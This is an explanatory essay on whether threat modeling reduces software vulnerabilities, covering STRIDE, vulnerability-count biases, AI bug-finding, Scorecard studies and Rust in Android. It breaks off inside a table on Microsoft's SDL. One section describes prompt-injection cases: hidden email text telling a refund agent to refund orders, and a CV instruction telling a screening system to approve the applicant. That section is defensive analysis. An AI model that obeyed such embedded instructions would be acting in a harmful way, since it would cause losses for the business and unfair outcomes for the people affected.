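# Does threat modeling measurably reduce vulnerabilities, and what that implies for AI agents

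## What threat modeling is and how it could reduce vulnerabilities

Threat modeling is the structured analysis of a system's design to find what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. A software team usually does this with a diagram of the planned system and a list of ways someone could misuse it, ideally before writing much code. Microsoft's version, probably the best known, began with an internal memo, *The threats to our products*, in which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) recommended that every product team look for threats during design.

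Supporters of threat modeling expect it to lead to software with fewer vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit. This is plausible, but it is easy to believe without evidence because a threat modeling session produces a document whether or not the product becomes safer.

### Four questions

Adam Shostack, who ran the threat modeling part of Microsoft's security program, reduced the practice to four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why each question is worded as it is.

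The question "What are we working on?" focuses the team on the part of the system that is changing now, and the team usually answers it with a drawing. Shostack avoids the word "building" because it prompts people to reopen everything they have already built, and finished software is hard to change.

The question "What can go wrong?" is worded plainly so that an executive or an intern can answer it. The answers don't have to involve an attacker. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, a free guide from a software security nonprofit, counts the failure of a storage device as a threat.

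A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, eliminating it (by dropping the feature, for example), accepting it or transferring it to someone else. Shostack also treats repairs as separate from threat modeling, just as fixing bugs isn't counted as part of testing. The threat modeling may be over once the issues are in the team's tracking system. That separation is reasonable, but it means a team can finish a threat model without changing the product.

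The question "Did we do a good job?" was at first a check on the paperwork, such as whether the team had a diagram and had found some threats. Shostack later extended it to whether the team filed tickets and fixed the problems and, over the long run, whether penetration tests (attacks by hired testers), bug bounties and incident reports turn up fewer or milder issues. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which Shostack and fourteen other practitioners wrote in 2020, softens the question to whether the team did a "good enough" job. When the method was young, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues conceded in *Threat Modeling*, Microsoft's main how-to article from 2006, that there were no well-established ways to measure a threat model's quality.

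### Threats, vulnerabilities and mitigations

A threat is a way someone or something could cause harm through the system, whether or not a flaw exists yet. A vulnerability is a flaw in a built system that an attacker can exploit. A mitigation is a design change or control meant to remove a threat or limit its harm.

An example from Kohnfelder and Garg shows the difference between a threat and a vulnerability. An eavesdropper records a message that debits a bank account and sends it to the bank's server again. The threat is that the debit could be repeated, and the vulnerability is that the server does not check the sequence of messages. Numbering the messages so that the server can reject a repeat would be a mitigation. A designer can list the threat before any server exists, and it stays on the list even if the programmers implement the numbering correctly. A team that has listed sixty threats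 may therefore have found no vulnerabilities.

### STRIDE on a small web shop

STRIDE, the best-known way to structure the question of what can go wrong, is a list of six threat types. Each type violates a property that a secure system should have. In the version that Hernan and colleagues describe, each type applies only to certain kinds of element in the team's diagram.

| Threat type | Meaning | Property at stake | Where to look for it |
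|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | Authentication | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Doing something and plausibly denying it | Non-repudiation | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to the wrong people | Confidentiality | Processes, data stores, data flows |
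| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | Availability | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | Authorization | Processes |

Suppose a small company sells mugs through its website, and an outside provider processes card payments. The team starts by drawing a data flow diagram of the system. Rectangles represent external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), circles represent processes (running code), parallel lines represent data stores, and arrows represent data flows.

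A first sketch would probably show the customer, the shop application, the order database and the payment provider, but nobody reading the orders from the database. Hernan and colleagues deliberately make the same mistake in their worked example, a system for collecting sales figures. Their rule for catching it is that every data store needs both a writer and a reader. In the mug shop, the missing reader is the clerk who packs the parcels. Adding the clerk to the diagram also means adding the page the clerk uses, which lists every customer's address.

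The next step is to draw trust boundaries, dotted lines that mark where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes them as places where the two sides operate at different privilege levels. The mug shop has one between its servers and the internet, where the customer, the clerk's laptop and the payment provider are. The shop needs to check data that crosses this boundary, because an attacker can bypass its web page and send the server any message.

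The finished diagram has three external entities, one process, one data store and eight one-way flows. Applying the table to these 13 elements gives 39 combinations to consider (6 for the entities, 6 for the process, 3 for the store and 24 for the flows). According to Shostack, diagrams at Microsoft typically had between 10 and 150 elements, so larger teams group similar elements and analyze them once.

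The team has to turn a combination such as "tampering, payment confirmation" into a concrete threat, by brainstorming or with a checklist of known attacks. A checklist can help the team find attacks it has missed. Hernan and colleagues had gone through their whole sales system before a standard list of questions led them to an attack they had overlooked, in which a salesperson submits the same genuine figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii. The table below gives a few of the threats the mug shop's team might list, including a similar attack.

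| Element | Type | Threat | Vulnerability that would make it real | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Spoofing | A stranger logs in as a customer | The login page allows unlimited password guesses | Limit guesses; require a second proof of identity |
| Customer | Repudiation | A buyer denies having placed an order | The shop keeps no record of who ordered what | Keep a protected log of orders |
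| Order sent to the shop | Tampering | A buyer changes the price in the order | The shop charges whatever price the browser sends | Look up the price in the shop's own database |
| Payment confirmation | Tampering | A buyer reuses a genuine "paid" message for a second order | The shop does not tie each message to one order | Give every payment a unique number and accept it once |
| Page sent to the customer | Information disclosure | Someone on the same network reads the address | The connection is not encrypted | Encrypt it |
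| Shop application | Denial of service | A script sends searches until the site stalls | Searches have no limit | Limit searches per visitor |
| Shop application | Elevation of privilege | A customer opens the clerk's page | The page checks for a login but not for the clerk's role | Check the role on every request |

Shostack's 2008 paper ranks mitigations in order of preference: redesign, standard controls, custom controls (with caution), and accepting the risk under company policy. The mug shop's best decision may be the redesign it made at the start, when it left card numbers to the payment provider, because it can't leak numbers it never stores.

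STRIDE has well-known limits. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* warns that the categories overlap considerably, which matters little for finding threats but more for counting them. Hernan and colleagues admit that components that are each safe from a threat may not be safe when combined. Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, adds that STRIDE may miss important design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch. Shostack had found this advice meaningless to many engineers, and suggested that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to understand the difficulty. If both are right, results will depend heavily on who does the threat modeling.

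### The program around it

At Microsoft, threat modeling is one part of the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security practices that the company made mandatory in 2004 and still requires of all its development teams. Microsoft describes the SDL as covering requirements, design, implementation, verification and release, with staff training before and incident response after. Teams create threat models in the design phase. Later phases add automated code analysis, fuzz testing (feeding a program malformed data to see whether it fails) and penetration tests, which find many flaws that no one could see on a diagram. A drop in vulnerabilities after a company adopts the SDL, such as the one Microsoft reported, therefore results from all these practices together, and threat modeling's share of it is unknown.

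### AI agents and prompt injection

The SDL now covers AI, and Microsoft (2026) lists threat modeling for AI among the additions. Much of the new difficulty comes from AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The US standards agency NIST similarly describes agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools.

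Suppose the mug shop adds an agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. A customer sends an email containing an instruction, in invisible white text, to refund the last ten orders. If the agent obeys, the shop has suffered a prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for a screening system to approve it.

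The title refers to an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably stop that attack because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. It is better to limit what a deceived agent can do, for instance with a refund cap in ordinary code that the model cannot alter. Testers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Several groups have adapted STRIDE to such systems, but the mug shop's old diagram can already represent the problem as an email crossing a trust boundary.

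### From a list of threats to fewer flaws

For threat modeling to reduce vulnerabilities by the direct route, a would-be flaw has to pass through several steps, and some flaws drop out at each one. A simple product describes this:

vulnerabilities avoided = N × a × r × f × e

- N is the number of flaws that would otherwise ship.
- a is the share of those that an analysis of the design could catch.
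- r is the share of the catchable flaws for which the team lists a matching threat.
- f is the share of the listed threats that the team acts on.
- e is the share of those actions that work.

Here is an example with fictional inputs, chosen only for easy arithmetic. A product would ship with 100 flaws, and half of them are visible in the design. The team lists threats for half of the visible ones, acts on half of its list, and 80% of its changes work:

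100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10

The team could have caught 50 of the 100 flaws. It listed 25, acted on 12.5 and prevented 10, so the other 90 ship. None of the four shares is very low by itself, but multiplied together they come to only a tenth.

No share can exceed 1, so the result can't be larger than N times the smallest share. If the team acts on only a tenth of its list, it prevents at most 10 flaws even if every other share is 1, and only 2 with the other numbers from the example. How much it helps to improve one share therefore depends on the others. A tool that doubles r, so that the team lists every catchable flaw, raises the original result from 10 to 20, but only from 2 to 4 for the team that acts on a tenth of its list.

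N is smaller than it first appears because it excludes vulnerabilities that the rest of the development process would have caught anyway. If a penetration test would have exposed the clerk's unprotected page a week before launch, finding it at the whiteboard saves money and avoids arguments but doesn't prevent a shipped vulnerability. Shostack's main case for threat modeling, "measure twice, cut once," is about cost, and it can hold even where the number of vulnerabilities doesn't change. Researchers who count vulnerabilities usually divide the number of known ones by the size of the code to compare large and small products. This ratio is called vulnerability density.

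The value of a depends on the software. *Automated Reasoning for Vulnerability Management by Design* (2025) separates implementation vulnerabilities, which are in a particular component's code, from classes of vulnerability that a design can address at the root. The missing role check on the clerk's page is easy to find on a diagram. A mistake in the code that resizes the photographs of mugs is hard to find that way, but a decision to write that code in a safer language could prevent it. *Examining the Relationship of Code and Architectural Smells with Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) cites an earlier evaluation of 45 e-business applications in which poor design caused 70% of security defects. That figure is second-hand and covers only one kind of software, so it is weak evidence for the value of a in general. The share may also be rising. Shostack expects that as the industry gets rid of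 memory errors, a large family of coding mistakes, the issues that threat modeling exposes will grow in number and importance.

Experiments come closest to measuring r. They report recall, the share of real threats or known vulnerabilities that an analysis finds, and precision, the share of the listed threats that are valid. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had teams of students apply STRIDE. The average team found about 21 valid threats and overlooked about 39. Recall of threats only approximates r, because many valid threats would never have become flaws in the product. Precision isn't in the formula, but low precision can still make threat modeling less effective, because a team that has to sort through invalid threats may stop acting on the valid ones.

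Accepting a small risk can be the right decision, so a value of f below 1 is not always a failure, but the flaw still ships. To address e, Microsoft currently advises teams to test that their mitigations work as intended. It also recommends partial mitigations that slow an attacker down or limit the damage, but the formula doesn't capture these well. For example, a refund cap leaves the mug shop's agent as easy to fool as before, so the number of vulnerabilities stays the same while the possible loss falls.

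The formula also treats all flaws as equal. Kohnfelder and Garg wrote that a system is typically no more secure than its weakest link, so preventing ten flaws could improve security a lot or hardly at all, depending on which flaws remain.

Its largest omission is what people learn from threat modeling. Shostack's 2008 paper lists three goals for threat modeling at Microsoft: to make products more secure, to document the analysis, and to train people to think about security even when they are not threat modeling. A developer who has seen the price-tampering trick once may never write a shop that trusts the browser, which lowers N in later products even though no threat list records it. Such gains are hard to trace. Shostack recalls a team that asked a Microsoft threat modeling mailing list about a design problem, quickly got several suggestions and picked one. The product improved with little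 effort, and probably no one wrote down the other suggestions.

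## What vulnerability counts can and cannot show

The obvious test of threat modeling is to compare the number of vulnerabilities in products whose teams did it with the number in products whose teams did not. Vendors and researchers list most of the vulnerabilities they disclose in CVE, a public catalog, so the counts are easy to get and to adjust for code size. But a low count is hard to interpret, because it can mean either that a product has few flaws or that few people have looked for them.

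Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray (2005), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems*, built this distinction into their definition of vulnerability density. The true density would count every vulnerability in the code. Nobody knows that number, so researchers have to work with the known density, which counts only what someone has already found. The difference between the two is the residual density, the flaws that are still waiting for a finder. Put another way:

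known density = true density × share of vulnerabilities found

Comparing the known densities of two products therefore makes sense only if people have found about the same share of the vulnerabilities in each.

### More searching, same code

Suppose the mug shop's software has 50,000 lines and contains 40 vulnerabilities. A hired tester finds 4 of them, so the known density is 4/50, or 0.08 per thousand lines. The shop then runs an AI bug-finding tool over the same code and finds another 16. The known density is now 20/50, or 0.40, which is five times higher even though the code hasn't changed.

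Suppose the team had threat modeled the shop before writing it and prevented 10 of the 40 flaws. If the same tester and tool again found half of the flaws present, they would report 15 of the remaining 30.

| | Flaws in the code | Share found | Known flaws | Known density (per thousand lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat modeling, tester only | 40 | 10% | 4 | 0.08 |
| No threat modeling, tester and AI tool | 40 | 50% | 20 | 0.40 |
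| Threat modeling, tester and AI tool | 30 | 50% | 15 | 0.30 |

The fair comparison is between the bottom row and the middle one, where the density is a third higher than with threat modeling. But a company that did threat model its shop cannot observe the middle row. A manager who compares the bottom row with the top one instead would conclude that vulnerabilities nearly quadrupled after the team took up threat modeling.

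A public catalog can list only a small share of a system's vulnerabilities. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which researchers applied five detection techniques to OpenMRS, a medical records system, and identified 1,047 vulnerabilities. The public catalog listed 11 at the time. Even if many of the 1,047 were minor, a study that relied on the catalog would have counted about 1% as many.

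Vulnerability counts depend partly on how hard people search for flaws. A company that starts threat modeling has usually decided to take security seriously in general, so it is likely to pay for more testing too. Testing before release lowers the public count because the team fixes those flaws without announcing them, while a bug bounty after release raises it. The resulting bias can go in either direction, and its size is unknown.

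### Windows, OpenBSD and the age of code

Alhazmi and his coauthors calculated known densities for five versions of Windows, using the vulnerabilities on record in January 2005. Converted to millions of lines, their figures are:

| System | Release | Million lines | Known vulnerabilities | Per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 | 1995 | 15 | 50 | 3.3 |
| Windows NT 4.0 | 1996 | 16 | 179 | 11.2 |
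| Windows 98 | 1998 | 18 | 66 | 3.7 |
| Windows 2000 | 2000 | 35 | 170 | 4.9 |
| Windows XP | 2001 | 40 | 88 | 2.2 |

Windows XP has the lowest vulnerability density. Alhazmi and colleagues attributed this to XP being the newest system, saying that people had found only a fraction of its vulnerabilities and that the number would probably rise a lot. They suggested two explanations for Windows NT, whose density was about three times that of Windows 95 or 98. NT was a server system, so more of its code dealt with outside access, and it had probably been tested more thoroughly. The first explanation would make NT less secure, while the second would only make it look less secure, and we can't distinguish them from the density alone.

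A product's vulnerability count can rise without any change to the product. For example, discoveries of flaws in Windows 98 had slowed, then picked up again when Windows XP came out. The two systems shared code, so people searching XP kept finding flaws that were also in Windows 98.

To describe this pattern, Alhazmi and colleagues used a simple growth model:

dy/dt = A·y·(B − y)

Here y is the number of vulnerabilities found so far, B is the total number to be found, and A is a constant. Discovery speeds up as the system gains users, because a flaw in a popular system is worth more to researchers and criminals. It slows down as fewer flaws remain to be found. The resulting S-shaped curve fit the data for all five Windows versions and two Linux versions.

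A reliable early estimate of B would let us compare products by their true totals. But the fitted value of B for Windows XP was 88, exactly the number of vulnerabilities already known, which implied that none were left, even though the same paper predicted many more. A close fit to past discoveries is evidently weak evidence about the flaws that remain.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) had better data in *Milk or Wine*. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security and whose code changes are all public. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced each one to the version that introduced it.

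Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied. At least 61% of the lines in the last version, seven and a half years later, had not changed since the first, so the early code wasn't especially bad. A team that adopted threat modeling in 1998 and applied it only to new work could have influenced at most 39% of the code by 2005. Its vulnerability count would still have included reports about code that nobody had threat modeled, making any improvement harder to see.

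Discovery was also slow. Finding half of the original vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years, and based on a statistical model, about a third were probably still undiscovered when the study ended. This delay makes early measurements of vulnerability density too low. Four years after version 2.4 was released, people had reported 9 vulnerabilities in its new code, or 21.4 per million lines. By the end of the study they had reported 14, or 33.0 per million, so an evaluation at four years would have missed over a third of them.

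Even 33.0 may reflect how closely people examined the code more than its quality. Version 2.4 introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, which together account for 5 of the 14 vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter point out that security code like this attracts people who hunt for vulnerabilities. The new code in version 2.8, written for the same project and about the same size, had no reported vulnerabilities.

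Dividing vulnerability counts by code size is also a problem, because it assumes that more code means more vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter tested this assumption on the eight versions that were at least four years old and found a correlation of 0.53, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Eight versions are too few to rule out a relationship, but the result does not strongly support the standard measure. Their method also counted a file as new if a developer renamed it and made one small edit, which lowered the apparent density of versions with many renamed files.

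These figures don't measure severity. During the study, OpenBSD's developers added protections that make many flaws much harder to exploit, such as placing data at random locations in memory. Like the mug shop's refund cap, these protections reduce what an attacker gains from a flaw, but the flaw still counts as one.

Reports of OpenBSD's original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had looked for such a decline in other systems and could not rule out that people keep finding flaws at a constant rate, in which case finding and fixing them would hardly improve the software. The OpenBSD data suggest that flaws do become scarcer, at least where developers work to find and fix them. But Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how many people were looking, so part of the decline could be due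 to people losing interest in old code.

### AI bug-finding since 2025

Changes in the effort spent looking for vulnerabilities have always made these studies harder to interpret. That effort used to change fairly slowly, but it jumped in 2026. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 disclosures across the industry in January and 10,740 in August, and concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery.

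The change is even clearer in individual products. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) compares updates with their equivalents a year earlier. Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, up from 309. Microsoft's July count was nearly five times as high as the year before. A recent update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, up from 11. Greater carelessness among Chrome's programmers is very unlikely to explain a 39-fold increase in one year.

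Much of what the tools find is old. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that Mozilla's disclosures for the Firefox browser rose sharply after Anthropic's models searched its engine for legacy bugs. As in the mug shop example, the flaws had been in the code for years, and the count rose because someone looked for them. The 66,000 in the headline is a forecast for all of 2026 by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*, a blog post by DefectDojo, which sells vulnerability management software, says the actual number passed that forecast with three months left in the year.

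Monthly vulnerability counts have become almost useless for judging a product. Google patched 25 Android vulnerabilities in October 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and 216 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*). Android's code can't have become nearly nine times worse in a month. The jump could come from more searching, from how Google groups its fixes into releases, or both.

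The kinds of flaw that people find are also changing. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports Google's finding that vulnerabilities discovered by AI are more likely to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine. Correcting the 2026 counts for AI would therefore require a different adjustment for each type of flaw, rather than dividing every count by two. The adjustment would probably also have to differ by product, since the tools have searched some products far more than others.

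A count of exploited vulnerabilities excludes the thousands that defenders find and fix first, but it depends on attackers' effort, so it could rise for a product whose code hasn't changed. Greig reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly building exploits for high-risk flaws, and think AI may be helping them analyze published patches.

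For a company that took up threat modeling in 2025, a before-and-after count of vulnerabilities is now almost useless for measuring the effect, because the share of flaws that get found is rising quickly and unevenly. A comparison with similar products over the same months could still work if the same tools have searched them all. In the long run, AI might make counts more informative. If everyone's tools eventually find nearly all the flaws in a piece of code, the number of known flaws will approach the true number.

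### Two studies of open-source packages

Researchers can also compare thousands of projects at one time to see whether those with better security practices have fewer vulnerabilities. Nusrat Zahan and Laurie Williams of North Carolina State University have done this twice, the first time with two colleagues, and got opposite results.

Both studies used Scorecard, an automated tool from the Open Source Security Foundation. It checks a project's GitHub repository for 18 practices, such as having a second person review code before it is merged, and scores each from 0 to 10. The overall score is an average weighted by the level of risk each check addresses: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low.

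In the 2022 study, Zahan and colleagues examined 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of reusable JavaScript and Python code. They expected packages with higher scores to have fewer reported vulnerabilities, but each additional point was associated with about 0.5 more. The relationship was statistically significant but weak, with the score accounting for 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts (an R-squared of 0.04). They also tested four models that used the individual practices as predictors instead of the overall score. Three explained between 9% and 12% of the variation, and the fourth did worse than guessing the average.

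This does not mean that good practices cause vulnerabilities, because popularity could explain the result. The packages in the study had an average of 72 million downloads, and popular packages attract both careful maintainers and people looking for flaws. The researchers suggested this explanation but had not controlled for popularity. They also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so they left out any package whose practices had prevented every vulnerability, which is the kind of success the study was meant to detect. The time periods also did not match, because Scorecard covered a project's last 90 days while the vulnerability reports covered its whole life.

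Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, fixed several of these problems. They studied 146,951 npm packages, including those with no known vulnerabilities, and recorded each package's age, size, contributors, downloads and number of dependencies (other packages it relies on). They then paired packages that scored above the median with packages that scored below it but were similar on these measures. The higher-scoring packages had 1.9 fewer vulnerabilities than the packages they were paired with. The average for all packages was 16.4.

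| | Published 2022 | Published 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages | 2,422 from npm and PyPI, all with a reported vulnerability | 146,951 from npm, with or without one |
| Outcome | Vulnerabilities ever reported in the package | Unfixed vulnerabilities in the project and its dependencies |
| Project characteristics taken into account | None | Age, size, contributors, downloads, dependencies |
| Higher score goes with | 0.5 more per point | 1.9 fewer, above the median versus below |

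The 2025 study was larger and better controlled than the earlier one, but it also measured a different outcome, so we can't conclude that it simply corrected the earlier result. Suppose two packages each depend on a library in which someone discovers five vulnerabilities. One maintainer installs the fixed version the next day and the other never does. The first package now has no open vulnerabilities and the second has five, although both maintainers write equally secure code. Prompt maintenance therefore improves the 2025 outcome. Such maintenance is valuable, but threat modeling is supposed to help developers write fewer flaws.

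The comparison also appears circular. Zahan and Williams took their outcome from Vulnerabilities, one of Scorecard's 18 checks, and the overall score appears to include that check too. The check gives 10 points to a project with no open vulnerabilities, 9 to a project with one, and 0 to a project with more than nine. If the overall score includes it, packages with many open vulnerabilities automatically have lower scores. The 2022 study had removed the check from its models of individual practices to avoid this kind of bias.

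The effect could be considerable. Ten of the checks gave a result for nearly every package, and their published weights add up to 57.5, including 7.5 for the Vulnerabilities check. For a package with only those ten results, going from no open vulnerabilities to more than nine lowers the score by 75/57.5, or about 1.3 points. About 90% of the packages scored below 3.6, so that difference could easily move a package from the upper half to the lower half. Some of the 1.9 is probably an artifact, but it is hard to say how much.

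The results for individual practices avoid the circularity. After matching, packages that did better on active maintenance, protected code branches, fixed versions of dependencies and having a license had fewer open vulnerabilities. The first three practices could plausibly help, but a license only sets legal terms for using the code and can't prevent a vulnerability. Its apparent benefit suggests that conscientious maintainers do many things well, including some that nobody measured, and that the matching did not fully account for this. The apparent benefits of the other three practices could have the same explanation.

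By contrast, packages that did more code review had more open vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams suggest that reviewers detect more flaws. This is reasonable, but if we interpret fewer vulnerabilities as a sign that a practice prevents them, and more vulnerabilities as a sign that it finds them, no result would count against the practice.

None of Scorecard's 18 checks looks directly for threat modeling. The tool can only detect practices that leave a recognizable trace in a repository, such as a setting or a file. A whiteboard conversation leaves no trace there, and a file called "threat model" would not show whether anyone acted on it. So neither study is evidence for or against threat modeling. But they show that a large sample is not enough, since the main question was about as open after the study of 147,000 packages as after the study of 2,400.

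### Design flaws and coding errors

Even a perfect count would include many vulnerabilities that threat modeling was unlikely to prevent. How much threat modeling could help depends on the share of vulnerabilities that a team could catch by analyzing the design (*a* in the earlier formula). The earlier evaluation of 45 e-business applications suggests that this share is high, since poor design caused 70% of their security defects. Data on memory errors suggest that it is much lower for other kinds of software.

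A memory error lets a program read or write outside the area of memory it should be using. For example, an attacker may be able to overwrite part of a program by sending it a specially made image to display. These errors are mistakes in individual lines of code, and they have been very common in software written in the older languages C and C++. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, compares their share of Android's vulnerabilities with an industry norm of 70%. In a product at that norm, design flaws can make up at most 30% of vulnerabilities.

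Both figures may well be right. Online shops mostly run on languages that rule out memory errors, so other kinds of flaw make up the whole count. The measured share of design flaws therefore depends heavily on the programming language and is a poor measure of the designers' work. In Android, memory errors fell from more than 70% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. This raised the maximum possible share of design flaws from under 30% to over 80%, and would have done so even if the number of design flaws had not changed.

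These shares are only upper limits, because the remaining vulnerabilities also include ordinary coding mistakes, such as a forgotten check on one input. They are also shares of known vulnerabilities, so they depend on what people are good at finding. Fuzz testing finds memory errors efficiently because they often crash the program. But nothing crashes when a customer opens the clerk's page in the mug shop, so a tool can detect that flaw only if it has been told that customers shouldn't see the page. Counts of known vulnerabilities therefore probably understate design flaws.

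The boundary between the two categories is also less clear than it sounds, because a design decision such as choosing a safer language can prevent coding mistakes. If a team treats the language as fixed, as most teams probably do, its analysis can't address those mistakes. So *a* depends partly on how much the team is willing to change.

### Memory-safe languages in Android

Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could cause a memory error, and the effect is visible in the vulnerability counts. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024.

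The gap in vulnerability density between Rust and C or C++ is even larger. According to Google (2022), nobody had found a memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code by late 2022, while many of its C and C++ components had historically had more than one per thousand lines. Three years later, Vander Stoep reported one near miss, an error in a Rust library for reading images that Google fixed before release. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, so counting that error gives 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with his figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

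All the biases described above apply here too. It is worth checking how much difference they could make:

- **Chance.** A count of one is very uncertain. By standard statistics it is compatible with a long-run average of up to about 5.6, which would be 1.1 per million lines. That is still about 900 times lower than 1,000.
- **Delay and effort.** The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to search it. If they had found only 1% of its memory errors, the true density would be 20 per million lines, or one fiftieth of the C and C++ figure.
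- **The baseline.** Vander Stoep does not explain how Google arrived at 1,000, which is about 150 times the average that Ozment and Schechter found for OpenBSD (6.6 per million lines, counting vulnerabilities of every kind). Even against 6.6, Rust's 0.2 would be 33 times lower.

The advantage could disappear if all three were true at once, but that would take remarkably bad luck. An effect this large can be detected even when measurements are off by a factor of ten or more, but threat modeling is unlikely to have an effect that large. In the fictional example with the formula, a reasonably competent team prevented 10 of 100 flaws. Ozment and Schechter calculated a 95% confidence interval of 43 to 73 for their count of 58 vulnerabilities. A 10% reduction would be undetectable in a single product like that, even if search effort stayed constant, so a trial would need many products.

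The effect of Rust is easier to isolate for reasons besides its size. Anyone can see which language a line of code is in, so it is clear which code received the treatment. With threat modeling, even the developers may not know whether a particular function resulted from something the team discussed. Google engineers also use the two languages in the same product at the same time, and many write both. This makes it much less likely that the better results come from better programmers, which the Scorecard studies could not rule out. Some differences remain, since teams may choose Rust for different kinds of components.

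Rust's compiler targets memory errors and isn't designed to catch flaws such as a missing role check, so Android's other vulnerabilities can serve as a rough comparison group. The share of Android's vulnerabilities that were memory errors fell from over 70% to under 20%. If people had merely stopped searching Android, reports of both kinds should have declined together, and that share would have stayed about the same.

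Researchers could borrow this approach for threat modeling. Suppose a company finds 20 missing role checks and 20 image-processing errors in its products one year. It then starts threat modeling, which should reduce the missing role checks but hardly affect the image-processing errors. Two years later, with better tools for finding flaws, it finds 10 missing role checks and 40 image-processing errors. If the image errors doubled only because of better searching, the company should have expected to find 40 missing role checks without threat modeling. Finding only 10 would suggest that threat modeling helped, even though the total rose from 40 to 50.

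The method works only if the tools have improved equally for both kinds of flaw, and Google's finding about remote code execution is a reason to doubt that they have. The company would also have to decide in advance which flaws threat modeling ought to prevent. Otherwise it could pick whichever ones happened to decline. Still, this would be a much better test than the total count, and would require little more than sorting the vulnerabilities the company already records.

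## Microsoft's before-and-after figures and the spread of secure development programs

Probably the best-known evidence that a security program works comes from Microsoft, which compared products developed under its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) with older ones. In most comparisons, vulnerabilities or security fixes fell by half or more. Threat modeling was part of the program, but Microsoft changed many other things at the same time.

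### From a security push to a company rule

In January 2002, Bill Gates wrote an email calling on Microsoft to make its software much more secure and reliable. Steve Lipner and Michael Howard, who worked on security engineering at the company, describe what followed in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). Whole product groups went through "security pushes," in which everyone took security training and then concentrated on threat modeling, code review and security testing.

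Windows Server 2003 was already functionally complete and in beta testing when its team held the push. Most of its design was finished and it was too late for major changes to the architecture, though reviewers could still use a threat model to identify the most exposed code. SQL Server 2000 and Exchange 2000 were already on the market when their teams held pushes, and Microsoft delivered the results to customers in service packs (collections of fixes). The best-known early figures therefore provide little evidence about threat modeling during the design stage, when its supporters expect it to help most.

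In late 2002, Microsoft added a Final Security Review, in which a central team from outside the product group judges whether the software is ready to ship. According to Lipner and Howard, this review significantly affected the default settings of Windows Server 2003.

In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner dates the launch of the SDL itself to July 2004. It became mandatory for software that handles personal information, connects to a network or is meant for use in organizations. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) reports that the requirement covered about 90% of the company's products, excluding programs such as games for very young children.

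The version that Lipner and Howard describe had these parts:

| Stage | What the SDL added |
|---|---|
| Throughout | Yearly security training for engineers |
| Requirements | An adviser from the central security team |
| Design | Threat models; a record of everything exposed to attackers; fewer features on by default |
| Implementation | Coding standards, fuzz testing, code review, and static analysis (tools that scan code without running it) |
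| Verification | Another round of review and testing, including old code |
| Release | The Final Security Review, with penetration tests for major versions |
| After release | Analysis of reported flaws, to prevent similar ones |

### The published comparisons

Microsoft mostly counted security bulletins, the notices it publishes when it fixes a flaw. Gates gave several of the numbers in a 2004 progress report, which Howard quoted in a blog post for Microsoft. Howard gave another in an interview that Microsoft (2005) published. Softpedia, a technology news site, reported the numbers for Windows Vista, which also came from Microsoft staff.

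| Products compared | What Microsoft counted | Period | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
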